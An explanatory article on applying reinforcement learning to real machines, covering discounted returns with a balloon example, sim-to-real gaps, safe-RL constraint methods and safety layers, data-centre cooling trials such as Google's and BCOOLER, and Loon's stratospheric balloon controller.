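# Reinforcement Learning on Real Machines: Stratospheric Balloons, Self-Driving Cars and Robot Arms

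## What does it mean to put reinforcement learning in charge of a machine?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that earn higher scores. Its best-known early successes came in board games and video games, where a program can safely play millions of rounds. Engineers have since used RL to control stratospheric balloons, cars, robot arms and the cooling plants of data centres, where a bad decision can do damage.

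An RL controller differs from a conventional one mainly in where it gets its rule for turning sensor readings into commands. A control engineer normally works out the rule from a model of the machine and tunes it by hand. With RL, the engineer instead defines a score, and an algorithm searches for a rule that scores well. That rule is usually a neural network. The network's authority depends on the kind of command it gives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) separates low-level commands to joints and motors from mid-level ones, such as where to move the hand, and high-level ones that start a whole subroutine. A balloon controller that only picks "up", "down" or "stay" can leave the pumps and valves to ordinary software.

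### The vocabulary, and a small balloon

Reinforcement learning usually models the task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything that matters for the next step. The state describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment. For a balloon, this means its position, height, battery charge and the winds around it. The action is the command the controller issues next. The reward, r, is the number that scores the step. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Sensors rarely capture the full state, since they can't measure the wind everywhere, so in practice the policy works from the part they report.

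RL does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the controller effectively looks. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) formulates training as a search for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

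In a simple example, a balloon can go up, go down or stay at its height, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step near its target and 0 for every other step. The flight lasts six steps, and the balloon keeps its height after the first move. It starts near the target. The wind at its present height will carry it out of range after two steps, and the stronger wind above would do so after one. The wind below would carry it out of range at once, then bring it back after two steps and hold it there.

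| First move | Rewards | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stay | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| Down | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.79 | 0.47 |

With γ at 0.9, the balloon's best move is down, which gives up two rewards now for four later. Lowering γ to 0.5 makes staying the best move, even though the winds are the same.

The reward matters at least as much. Suppose the descent strains the hardware, so the designer subtracts a penalty from the first reward. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 1 is enough to prevent the descent, because it lowers the return from going down to 1.79, below the 1.90 from not descending. With a penalty of only 0.5, going down still returns more, at 2.29. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the warning that "a safety penalty is not a safety guarantee". The penalty is one more term in a sum,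 and enough reward elsewhere outweighs it.

The algorithms rely heavily on two further quantities. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the controller follows its policy from then on. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. If the policy is "always stay" and γ is 0.9, then at the start of the flight V is 1.90, while Q is 1.00 for up, 1.90 for staying and 2.79 for down. Since Q for down exceeds V, a policy that descends here is better. Value-based algorithms estimate Q from experience and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient algorithms instead adjust the network's weights to raise the estimated return, and actor-critic algorithms combine the two approaches.

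The return is "expected" because the outcome is uncertain. If the helpful wind below were there only half the time, and the balloon earned nothing when it was not, the expected return of going down would fall to 1.39 and staying would be the better move.

This mathematics does not guarantee that the machine will stay stable or within its limits. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees that come with each family of learning-based controllers. For model-free RL, which learns without building a model of how the machine behaves, they list "none intrinsic". Any guarantee has to come from something engineers add, such as a safety layer that checks the policy's commands.

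### Where the trial and error happens

An RL algorithm needs experience, and *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists three sources: a simulator, historical records, or the world itself. One of its examples is a simulator of stratospheric winds for training a balloon controller. On machines, the choice of source leads to three main ways of working, each with its own kind of risk.

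The most common approach among mature systems is to train a policy in simulation, freeze it and install it unchanged. Tang and colleagues found that most of the robots that had gone furthest outside the laboratory used this approach. All the crashes during training happen in software, and the policy that people test is the same one that later runs on the machine. The danger is that the simulator is wrong in a way that affects how the policy performs on the real machine.

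The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real machine. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the mismatch between the two environments from the performance gap it causes, which they define as the absolute difference between a policy's expected returns in each. In the balloon example, descending has an expected return of 2.79 in a simulator where the wind below always helps. If the real wind helps half the time, the true expected return is 1.39, and the performance gap is also 1.39.

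Simulator errors are worse than ordinary measurement error, which would sometimes overstate a policy's performance and sometimes understate it. Training searches for whatever scores highest, so it drifts towards situations where the simulator overstates performance. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, and that running it on hardware can endanger the robot and the people near it. They add that a perfect simulator is neither possible nor necessary. A policy that is robust to the differences between simulation and reality will transfer anyway, which is why engineers often vary friction, mass or sensor noise at random during training.

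*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, groups the mismatches between simulation and reality by cause. The simulated dynamics may be wrong, as when a motor responds later than the model predicts. The simulated sensors may produce too little noise. Training may have left out objects or starting positions that the robot encounters in use. Or the simulator may count a failure as a success, as when a part reaches the right depth in its slot but would not hold there. *Physical AI* reports that policies for legged walking now routinely transfer without real-world tuning, while policies for handling objects usually still need some real-world data. Transfer can fail outside these well-studied cases. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation failed almost completely on a low-cost test platform.

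Learning on the hardware itself avoids the simulator's errors, but the policy then makes its training mistakes on a physical machine. Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe (2025), in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, list collisions, falls and unsafe motor torques as results of naive exploration. A simulator could run thousands of copies of the machine, but there is usually only one real one, and somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. *WorldSample* (2026) identifies physical trial and error as the fundamental bottleneck for RL on real robot arms. The policy also keeps changing as it learns, so last week's safety test was run on a different controller. Pretraining in simulation shortens the process, but performance can drop when the policy moves to the hardware. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*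 (2026) cites an earlier study in which this happened with a widely used algorithm.

The newest of the three approaches starts with imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded human behaviour without using a reward, and then uses RL to improve that policy. It is now common for vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) divides this work by whether the RL stage runs on real robots or in simulation, so the approach has the risks of whichever is used. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) lists safety, the effort of resets and the amount of data needed as the usual constraints on RL with real robots. Starting with a competent policy should at least reduce blind exploration.

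Fine-tuning carries the particular risk that it can damage what the policy already does well. In one test in *WCM* (2026), a model that had learned from real demonstrations to pick up a carrot was trained for 1,000 more steps with RL in simulation. It became much better at grasping other objects and slightly worse at grasping the carrot. The loss was small and came from a single experiment, but an operator who looked only at the average would have missed it.

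### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's proposed actions with a recording that does not react to them. If the policy proposes to descend when the recorded balloon stayed at its height, the test registers a disagreement but does not show where the descent would have led. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, so the test shows the consequences of a bad choice.

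The distinction matters because errors compound. *Physical AI* restates a classic result about policies that imitate a human teacher. If such a policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the teacher encountered, its extra loss over T steps can grow on the order of T²ε rather than Tε, because one error may take the machine into situations that no demonstration covered, where it keeps making errors. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the policy would average about 0.1 errors if it stayed in the teacher's situations, but its expected loss can be on the order of 10 steps. An open-loop test measures something close to ε, so a policy can look excellent on the test and still do badly when it controls the machine.

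Closed-loop tests in simulation show the consequences of the controller's actions, but only as the simulator predicts them. Only a closed-loop test on the real machine shows the actual consequences, and it is expensive and possibly dangerous.

### Nine obstacles

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties in moving RL from research to use on real systems. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reorders that list and rewords some of the items. The table follows the 2020 order.

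| Challenge | Example on a machine |
|---|---|
| Learning on the live system from few samples | Robot time is expensive |
| Delays in actuators, sensors or rewards | The arm responds some time after the command |
| Many dimensions of state and action | The sensors and actuators of a data-centre cooling plant |
| Constraints that the controller should never or rarely violate | Limits on joint speed or acceleration |
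| Partial observability and change over time | Wear in a motor that no sensor reports |
| Several objectives, or a poorly specified reward | Fast operation against energy use and wear |
| Acting quickly enough | Smooth control of an arm needs low latency |
| Learning offline from another controller's logs | Records of people operating the robot remotely |
| Policies that operators can understand | An operator wants to know what the policy is trying to do |

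Only the item about constraints is explicitly about safety. The 2019 version called them "safety constraints", and the 2020 version uses the broader term "system constraints". Learning on the live system also concerns safety, since the 2019 paper requires the controller to act safely both during and after training. The reward affects safety when it leaves out a kind of harm (the 2019 wording included rewards that are "risk-sensitive"). Delays, slow computation and hidden wear are primarily engineering problems, but on a fast or heavy machine, a command that is late or based on wrong information can cause an accident. Learning from logs affects safety less directly. A well-run plant seldom breaks its own limits, so its records contain few examples of what to avoid, and sometimes nobody has written the limits down.

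The 2019 paper also calls for evaluations to report the worst case alongside the average and to count violations of each constraint separately. It allows for a fallback controller that can take over, but says the learned policy should not depend on it.

The team behind the 2020 study built these difficulties into simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a humanoid walk, and trained two leading algorithms on them. When the team combined several difficulties, the agents failed quickly, even at mild settings. Because the tasks were simulated and both algorithms date from 2018, the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The list of difficulties is less dated, and recent papers on robot learning still report problems with scarce data and unsafe exploration.

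The 2019 paper's premise that there is "rarely a good simulator" for real systems has held up less well. Several of the nine items on its list follow from having to learn on the real system, but much of the later progress came from machines for which somebody built a good enough simulator. For systems that are hard to simulate, such as the paper's example of cooling plants, nearly all of the original list still applies.

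### Six levels of maturity

Published successes range from a single laboratory demonstration to a product on sale, and the word "real-world" covers all of them. Tang and colleagues therefore grade each system by the setting in which its developers validated it:

- Level 0: simulation only
- Level 1: limited laboratory conditions
- Level 2: diverse laboratory conditions
- Level 3: confined real-world operation
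- Level 4: diverse, representative real-world operation
- Level 5: a commercial product

The survey found that four-legged walking was the most mature area as of 2024, with several companies reporting RL in robots that they sell. Robot arms lagged behind, and the survey described RL for urban driving as limited to simulation or strictly confined field tests.

They acknowledge that their grading is partly subjective and that they had only the developers' own reports to go on, many of which described a single real-world trial. The levels also ignore how hard the task is. A more important limitation for safety is that the scale records where a system has worked, not how often it fails. A product at level 5 may fail once a day or once a decade. The level also doesn't show whether RL controls all of the product or one small part.

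Newer surveys have not replaced the scale for RL. Ter and colleagues reuse it almost unchanged. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) went into far more detail in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, checking 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with help from a language model. They found industrial maturity "limited and uneven", and even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. However, many of these models involve no RL.

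*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) rates research activity, benchmark coverage and industrial deployment, each on a scale from 1 to 3. It gives laboratory work by robot hands a 3 for benchmark coverage and a 1 for deployment. According to the survey, food-service operators typically expect a robot to complete more than 95% of its tasks before they commit to long-term use, and one two-armed system for assembling food reached 75% after 26 hours of training.

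## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can change what the learning algorithm searches for during training, so that the finished policy tends to stay within safe limits. They can also put a check between the policy and the machine during operation. Cooling plants are useful for comparing the two approaches because several teams have published trials on working plants.

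The running example is a server room whose air should stay at or below 27 °C. The policy can save energy by cooling the room less.

### Limits in training

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the machine gets too close to a limit or crosses it. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the air-cooling units of a commercial data centre in China. Their reward falls as the fans speed up and the water valves open. It also loses one term for every temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the corridors that supply cool air to the servers:

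β ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

Here T is the measured temperature, ρ is the threshold and β is a weight. With temperatures in degrees and β at 1, the penalty is 0.13 two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 two degrees above it. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to keep the temperature somewhat below the threshold, although a large enough energy saving can still outweigh it.

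Someone also has to decide how large the penalty should be. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values for their plants. A building manager may know that the chilled water must stay below 45 °F but not how much energy saving would justify going one degree over.

A constrained Markov decision process avoids this problem by keeping the limit separate from the reward. Each step produces a reward and also a cost, such as 1 if the room is above 27 °C and 0 if it is not. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the task as:

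maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i

J(π) is the policy's expected return, Cᵢ(π) is its expected total for the i-th cost, and bᵢ is the limit on that total. The designer can now state the limit directly, for example as an average of at most one violation per run.

The Lagrange-multiplier method solves this problem by turning the constraint back into a penalty, but one whose size the algorithm adjusts itself. With a single cost, the algorithm works with the quantity

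L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

where the multiplier λ is the current price of a violation and is never negative. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, measures the policy's cost, and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b))

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds its safety limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size η sets how quickly the weight changes.

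Suppose the algorithm can choose between two policies for the server room. The "warm" policy has a return of 10 and three violations per run, while the "cool" policy has a return of 6 and no violations. The budget is one violation per run, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.

| Round | λ | Warm (10 − 3λ) | Cool | Choice | Violations | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Warm | 3 | 1 |
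| 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | Warm | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Cool | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 | Cool | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 6 | Warm | 3 | 2 |

From round 2 onwards, the algorithm repeats a cycle of one warm round and two cool ones, averaging exactly one violation and a return of 7.33 per run. In theory this is the best solution, since always running cool would return only 6. But an engineer who stopped training after round 5 and installed the latest policy would get three violations in every run.

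In practice, the algorithm also only approximates the best policy and estimates its cost. If it solves the problem well, the trained policy's average cost is within budget in the environment where it trained, though the policy may exceed the budget during training. After training, λ has no effect, and the method does not check individual commands on the real machine.

### Why a limit on the average does not protect a single run

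A policy that has no violations in 99 runs and 100 in the last still meets the limit of one violation per run, because its average is exactly one. If each violation is a five-minute step above 27 °C, the servers overheat for more than eight hours in that last run. If such a run comes up at random one time in a hundred, a test of 50 runs has a 60% chance of missing it.

Gu and colleagues describe several other forms of the constraint. One discounts later costs, just as the return discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start, so a policy could stay within budget by delaying its violations until late in the run. Another form requires the total cost to stay within budget with at least a chosen probability. The policy above passes if that probability is 95%, because 99% of its runs have no violations. It fails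 at 99.9%, but even that stricter constraint does not limit how bad the remaining 0.1% of runs can be.

Plant operators usually use "limit" to mean an instantaneous constraint, which applies at every step. Gu and colleagues found that only a few of the methods built on constrained Markov decision processes work with immediate costs. Enforcing such a limit on a real machine generally requires a mechanism that runs at every step.

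### Checking each command

A safety layer can correct the policy's command before the machine receives it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, use a projection, which replaces an unsafe action a with the nearest safe one:

a_safe = the a′ in the safe set that minimises ‖a′ − a‖

Suppose an engineer requires the fan speed and the valve opening, both in percent, to add up to at least 100. If the policy proposes 40 and 50, the safety layer sends the nearest safe pair, 45 and 55, instead. It leaves a proposal of 60 and 50 unchanged. When the limits are linear, as here, finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

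Projection guarantees that the commands themselves stay within limits at every step, however bad the policy is, as long as the limits are right and at least one action satisfies them all. Limits on temperature are harder to enforce, because the layer has to predict the temperature that a command will cause. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* describes a 2025 design that uses thermodynamic models to do this, and describes the benefit as fewer violations rather than none. Projection can also reduce performance, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The nearest safe action is not necessarily the one that uses the least energy.

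There is some evidence that correcting a controller's actions works better than penalizing violations in its reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a cooling controller that combined imitation learning with a step that corrected the policy's actions. It had far fewer temperature violations than controllers trained with a reward penalty and still saved substantial power. However, some of the improvement may come from the imitation learning rather than the correction step.

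A safety layer can also veto actions instead of correcting them. The controller generates many candidates, the safety layer discards any that would break a limit, and the controller takes the best of the rest. This avoids the problem with the nearest action, but sometimes no candidate is left.

Both designs can fail if they look only one step ahead. A room at 26.9 °C is within its limit, but if it is warming quickly, even full cooling may come too late. A control barrier function deals with this by limiting how fast the machine may approach the boundary. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. For the server room, h can be 27 − T. Every command then has to satisfy

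h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.25, a room at 25 °C may warm by at most half a degree in the next step. At 26 °C it may warm by a quarter of a degree, and at 27 °C not at all. The safety layer sends whichever command is nearest to the policy's choice and meets this condition.

If the condition holds at every step, h never becomes negative, so a machine that starts within its limits stays there. The proof assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly (or that there is a margin for its errors), that the sensors measure the current state correctly, and that some command always meets the condition. If a surge in computing can warm the room by half a degree even at full cooling, no command meets the condition once the room is above 25 °C. The engineer then needs a more cautious h, which can be difficult to find for a complicated machine.

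Runtime assurance lets the policy's commands through until a monitor detects danger, then gives control to a fallback controller. Suppose the room can warm by 0.2 °C per minute, the fallback controller needs four minutes to stop the rise, and the monitor checks every five minutes. In the worst case, the room crosses the monitor's threshold just after a check and warms for another nine minutes, by 1.8 °C. The threshold therefore has to be no higher than 25.2 °C to keep the room from exceeding 27 °C.

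The guarantee depends on the worst-case warming rate, the sensors, and a fallback controller that can recover from any state in which it might take over. Because it does not depend on the policy, engineers can verify a simple monitor and controller without having to understand the neural network. However, the system loses some performance whenever the monitor switches to the fallback earlier than necessary.

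A monitor can also detect situations unlike those in training. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, included this in a checklist that treats training, runtime detection, automatic overrides and human intervention as separate questions. Three specialists tried the checklist on their own projects. One, working on obstacle avoidance for drones, proposed measuring how far each observation lies from the training data. Another, working on drone routes, said they had no complete answer.

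Loon's balloons and Waymo's cars also have checks outside the learned policy, and people do a similar job when they stop a robot arm during training.

### Google's data centres, from advice to control

A large cooling plant chills water, circulates it to absorb heat, and releases that heat outdoors, often through cooling towers. A supervisory controller chooses the target temperatures and flows, called setpoints, that ordinary local controllers maintain.

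In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended actions to data-centre operators, who vetted them and carried them out. Google reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics later objected that the claim was neither peer-reviewed nor reproducible.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the move from recommendations to direct control. The operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the operators asked whether the system could do it itself. By August 2018 it was controlling cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings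 from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied its safety constraints.

Google put most of the safeguards outside the neural networks. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits written by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its conventional rules. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings.

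Gasparik and colleagues report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. These are the company's own figures, measured against a historical baseline rather than a conventional controller running over the same period. One operator praised the system for using winter conditions to produce colder water, so the weather may explain part of the increase.

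It is not entirely clear that this was RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL because no public primary source rules out predictive control. Google did use predictive control elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a system that learned a linear model of a server floor and replanned its actions at each step. But Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own algorithm RL and say it is similar to the one that controlled the data centres, so RL is the more likely description.

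### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues applied the approach at two new sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings. The other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their controller, BCOOLER, chose 12 values every five minutes, such as chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. The team had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER learned from plant data and retrained every day.

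Writing down the limits took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in a form a computer could use. The team worked with Trane and the managers to define 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations, such as water temperatures. Some constraints conflicted, and at times they ruled out every action. The team also found that the old controller took actions the constraints forbade for BCOOLER, and relaxed several limits after discussing them with Trane. Some sensors used different units from the limits that applied to them.

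BCOOLER ruled out actions that might break its constraints before choosing one. At each step it generated up to about 100,000 actions that satisfied all the action constraints, so it could guarantee that those were met. For the observation constraints, it had to rely on predictions from an ensemble of ten neural networks. It added the spread of the ten predictions to their average and discarded the action if the sum exceeded the limit. With a limit of 45 °F and an average prediction of 44 °F, for example, it would discard the action if the spread was more than 1 °F. BCOOLER then usually took the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it explored, favouring promising actions for which the networks' predictions differed.

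The team wrote rules to set the number of chillers running, rather than leaving that decision to the learned part of the controller. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The old rule-based system ran the plant by default and served as the fallback controller. BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the old system if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than the tolerable amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. Trane or the BCOOLER team could also switch it off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

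The trial lasted three months at each site, with BCOOLER and the old system controlling the plant on alternate days. The team left out the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. It then compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building.

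This is much better evidence than Google's comparison with a historical baseline. Engineers had also tuned the old system before the trial, which made it harder to beat. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment has little spare capacity. Both trials took place as the seasons changed, so the results may overstate the savings in a hot summer. The team also fixed software during the trials and could not test which parts of the design mattered.

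Well-tuned rules can leave little for RL to improve. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, 2026) compared RL with tuned rules in four simulations of an office building in Brisbane. In two of them, RL beat a well-chosen rule by only 1.3% and 0.18%. When the task was to cool the building before electricity became expensive, a hand-tuned rule achieved a 12.0% reduction, compared with 5.6% for RL.

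Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old system did. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight. This result is reasonable for a building, where a small violation may cause only some discomfort, but it would not be good enough for a limit that protects someone's life.

A safety limit also depends on the accuracy of its sensor, as one of BCOOLER's improvements shows. The shared supply pipe had a limit of 45 °F, and its sensor read two degrees lower than the sensors in the chillers. BCOOLER could therefore set a chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit. Luo and colleagues count this as a successful correction for poor calibration. But if the shared pipe's sensor was the inaccurate one, the water was too warm, and a safety layer that used the same sensor would not have caught it.

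### Which limits do deployed systems rely on?

Google's system and BCOOLER relied mainly on limits applied while they were running. Luo and colleagues defined a constrained problem, but BCOOLER enforced the constraints by filtering actions at each step rather than by adjusting a multiplier during training. Because they considered it impossible to guarantee that future observations would stay within limits, they added rules and a way to switch back to the old system.

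The best evidence for relying on training comes from Zhan and colleagues. Their policy learned from 15 to 20 months of plant records, with no simulator and no exploration on the plant. The reward penalized breaches of the temperature limits, and the policy server sent its commands directly to the cooling units. The system ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without a temperature violation.

People limited the risk in other ways, however. The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four of the cooling units in each of two server rooms, while conventional feedback controllers ran the rest. The team moved on to six units, and then to all of them, after earlier tests had gone well. It also inspected candidate policies in open-loop tests before using them, and averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes.

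The penalty did not need careful tuning. On a small test system with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues made the main temperature penalty five and ten times larger, and all the resulting policies stayed within the limit in six-hour tests with similar energy use. Two other learning methods saved energy on the same system but let the air get too warm. A reward penalty can evidently work well on a slow system with some thermal margin, but these results provide little evidence about how it would work on a fast machine or during a rare equipment failure.

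The energy results should also be read with care. The headline saving of 14–21% is a reduction in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use. In one room, the units' average power fell from about 24 kW to 21 kW in a six-day test, while the servers drew more than 550 kW. The policy controlled every unit in tests between September and November, but the baseline in the main comparison came from two days in May. A separate test compared 14 days of the policy with the following 14 days of conventional control and also favoured the policy, which strengthens the evidence for a real saving.

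Limits learned in simulation can fail on the real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that RL was more efficient than a rule-based controller over 90 simulated days, at 72.1% against 69.7%, but less efficient in three days of real operation, at 72.4% against 74.7%. RL also deviated much further from the required energy supply, even though the team had calibrated its simulator. Three days is too short to settle which controller is more efficient, but the supply problem appeared immediately.

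A controller that still has to learn is especially hard to keep safe when it first starts operating. Mulayim (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested each method for a month in an occupied house. Installing RL in another house would take an estimated one-third less engineering effort, but starting it safely was difficult. A limit outside the policy helps because it works from the first hour.

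Newer designs combine several protections. The system that Zhang and colleagues propose trains policies with penalties in a digital twin, a simulator updated with live data to match the plant. The twin then tests each proposed action, a safety layer corrects unsafe ones, and a human expert can approve, change or reject the result. Operators may well want this human review. In industry surveys that Zhang and colleagues cite, the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

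The best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules and kept temperature and humidity within limits throughout, but it was tested in a digital twin of a real data centre, not on the physical plant. The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86%, which is significant compared with a 4.09% saving, although some of the error should cancel when both controllers run in the same twin. The safety check also relies on the twin, so it would pass a dangerous action if the twin predicted the wrong temperature. The expert would review the same prediction, so the plant would still need local limits based on its own sensors.

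## How did reinforcement learning come to steer Loon's balloons, and how well did it fly them?

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their cooling plants, so BCOOLER had to learn from plant data. Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had a detailed simulator of its high-altitude balloons, which provided internet access in hard-to-serve areas. Loon trained a controller on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, then let the controller steer real balloons for weeks at a time. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido, Castro and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature*, describes the method and the test flights.

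Loon originally planned to let tens of thousands of balloons drift around the globe. According to the *Loon Library*, the company's own technical account of the project, by 2017 its software could instead send a balloon to a chosen region and hold it there for long periods. Holding a balloon near a fixed point is called station-keeping, the task in the *Nature* paper.

### Steering by altitude

A superpressure balloon has a strong envelope that keeps its volume nearly constant. The balloons in this task have no engine to push them sideways, so a controller can only change their height. Pumping air into the envelope as ballast makes the balloon heavier, so it sinks, and releasing the air makes it rise. Pumping takes power while releasing air takes almost none, according to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator Google later released. The wind may blow in a different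 direction at a different height, so the balloon travels by rising or sinking into a wind that suits it.

The goal is to keep the balloon within 50 km of a ground station, measured horizontally, so that the two can reliably exchange signals. Time within radius is the share of the flight the balloon spends within that distance.

The wind is hard to predict. A balloon measures it only at its own position, so the controller has readings from the balloon's path so far and from any nearby balloons, and depends on forecasts for everywhere else. Loon compared its main forecast with its balloons' measurements and found a mean error of about 4.5 metres per second even for the present moment, rising to 7 for a forecast ten days ahead. An error of 4.5 metres per second that lasted three hours would put a balloon 49 km from its predicted position, almost the full radius. Changing altitude is also slow,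 and a balloon takes two to four hours to cross its full height range, according to the *Loon Library*.

Power is the other constraint. Solar panels run the pump by day and charge a battery for the night, and the communications equipment draws on the same supply. Greaves and Castro (2022) explain in *The Balloon Learning Environment* that a balloon which uses too much power early in the night can barely manoeuvre until dawn. Some RL controllers in their simulator learned to descend in the afternoon, while solar power was plentiful, which let the balloon rise during the night using almost no power.

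A good controller also has to look well ahead, because sometimes no available wind blows towards the station and the balloon can only get back by zigzagging between winds, as a sailing boat tacks. In the released simulator, the controller can choose between three options every three minutes. Over two days this makes 960 decisions and 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences, far too many for a computer to check them all.

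### StationSeeker

Before RL, Loon's standard controller was StationSeeker, a hand-written rule that engineers had refined over several years. It divided the reachable altitudes into thin layers, scored each one and sent the balloon to the highest-scoring one.

The score depends on two quantities. Goodness, G, measures how useful the wind in a layer should be. Far from the station, a good wind is one that blows towards it. Close to the station, a good wind is a slow one, whatever its direction, and StationSeeker blends the two criteria in between. Confidence, C, is near 1 if a balloon has recently measured the wind in that layer and near 0 if there is only a forecast. Leaving out a very small term, the score works roughly like this:

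V = k(1 − C) + C × G

A layer about which nothing is known scores k, whatever its forecast, while a freshly measured layer scores its goodness. The constant k therefore sets how good a known wind has to be before the balloon stops looking for a better one. RL researchers call this the trade-off between exploring (gathering information) and exploiting (using the best option found so far).

With k at 0.5, a balloon might face these choices:

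| Layer | Confidence C | Goodness G | Score V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present altitude | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Higher | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Lower | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

StationSeeker would send the balloon up, although the forecast wind there is the worst of the three, because the forecast may be wrong and the present wind is mediocre. If the present wind had a goodness of 0.6, the balloon would stay. A higher k would make the balloon use more time and power exploring, while a lower k would make it stay in poor winds.

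Loon's engineers kept adjusting the rule, adding a penalty for long climbs and descents. They also found that balloons made long trips through familiar layers to learn about one small unfamiliar one, so they replaced the confidence for each layer alone with the average confidence along the route to it. These changes improved the rule, but StationSeeker still chose the layer with the best score at that moment instead of planning ahead. Any longer-term behaviour had to come from terms the engineers added to the rule.

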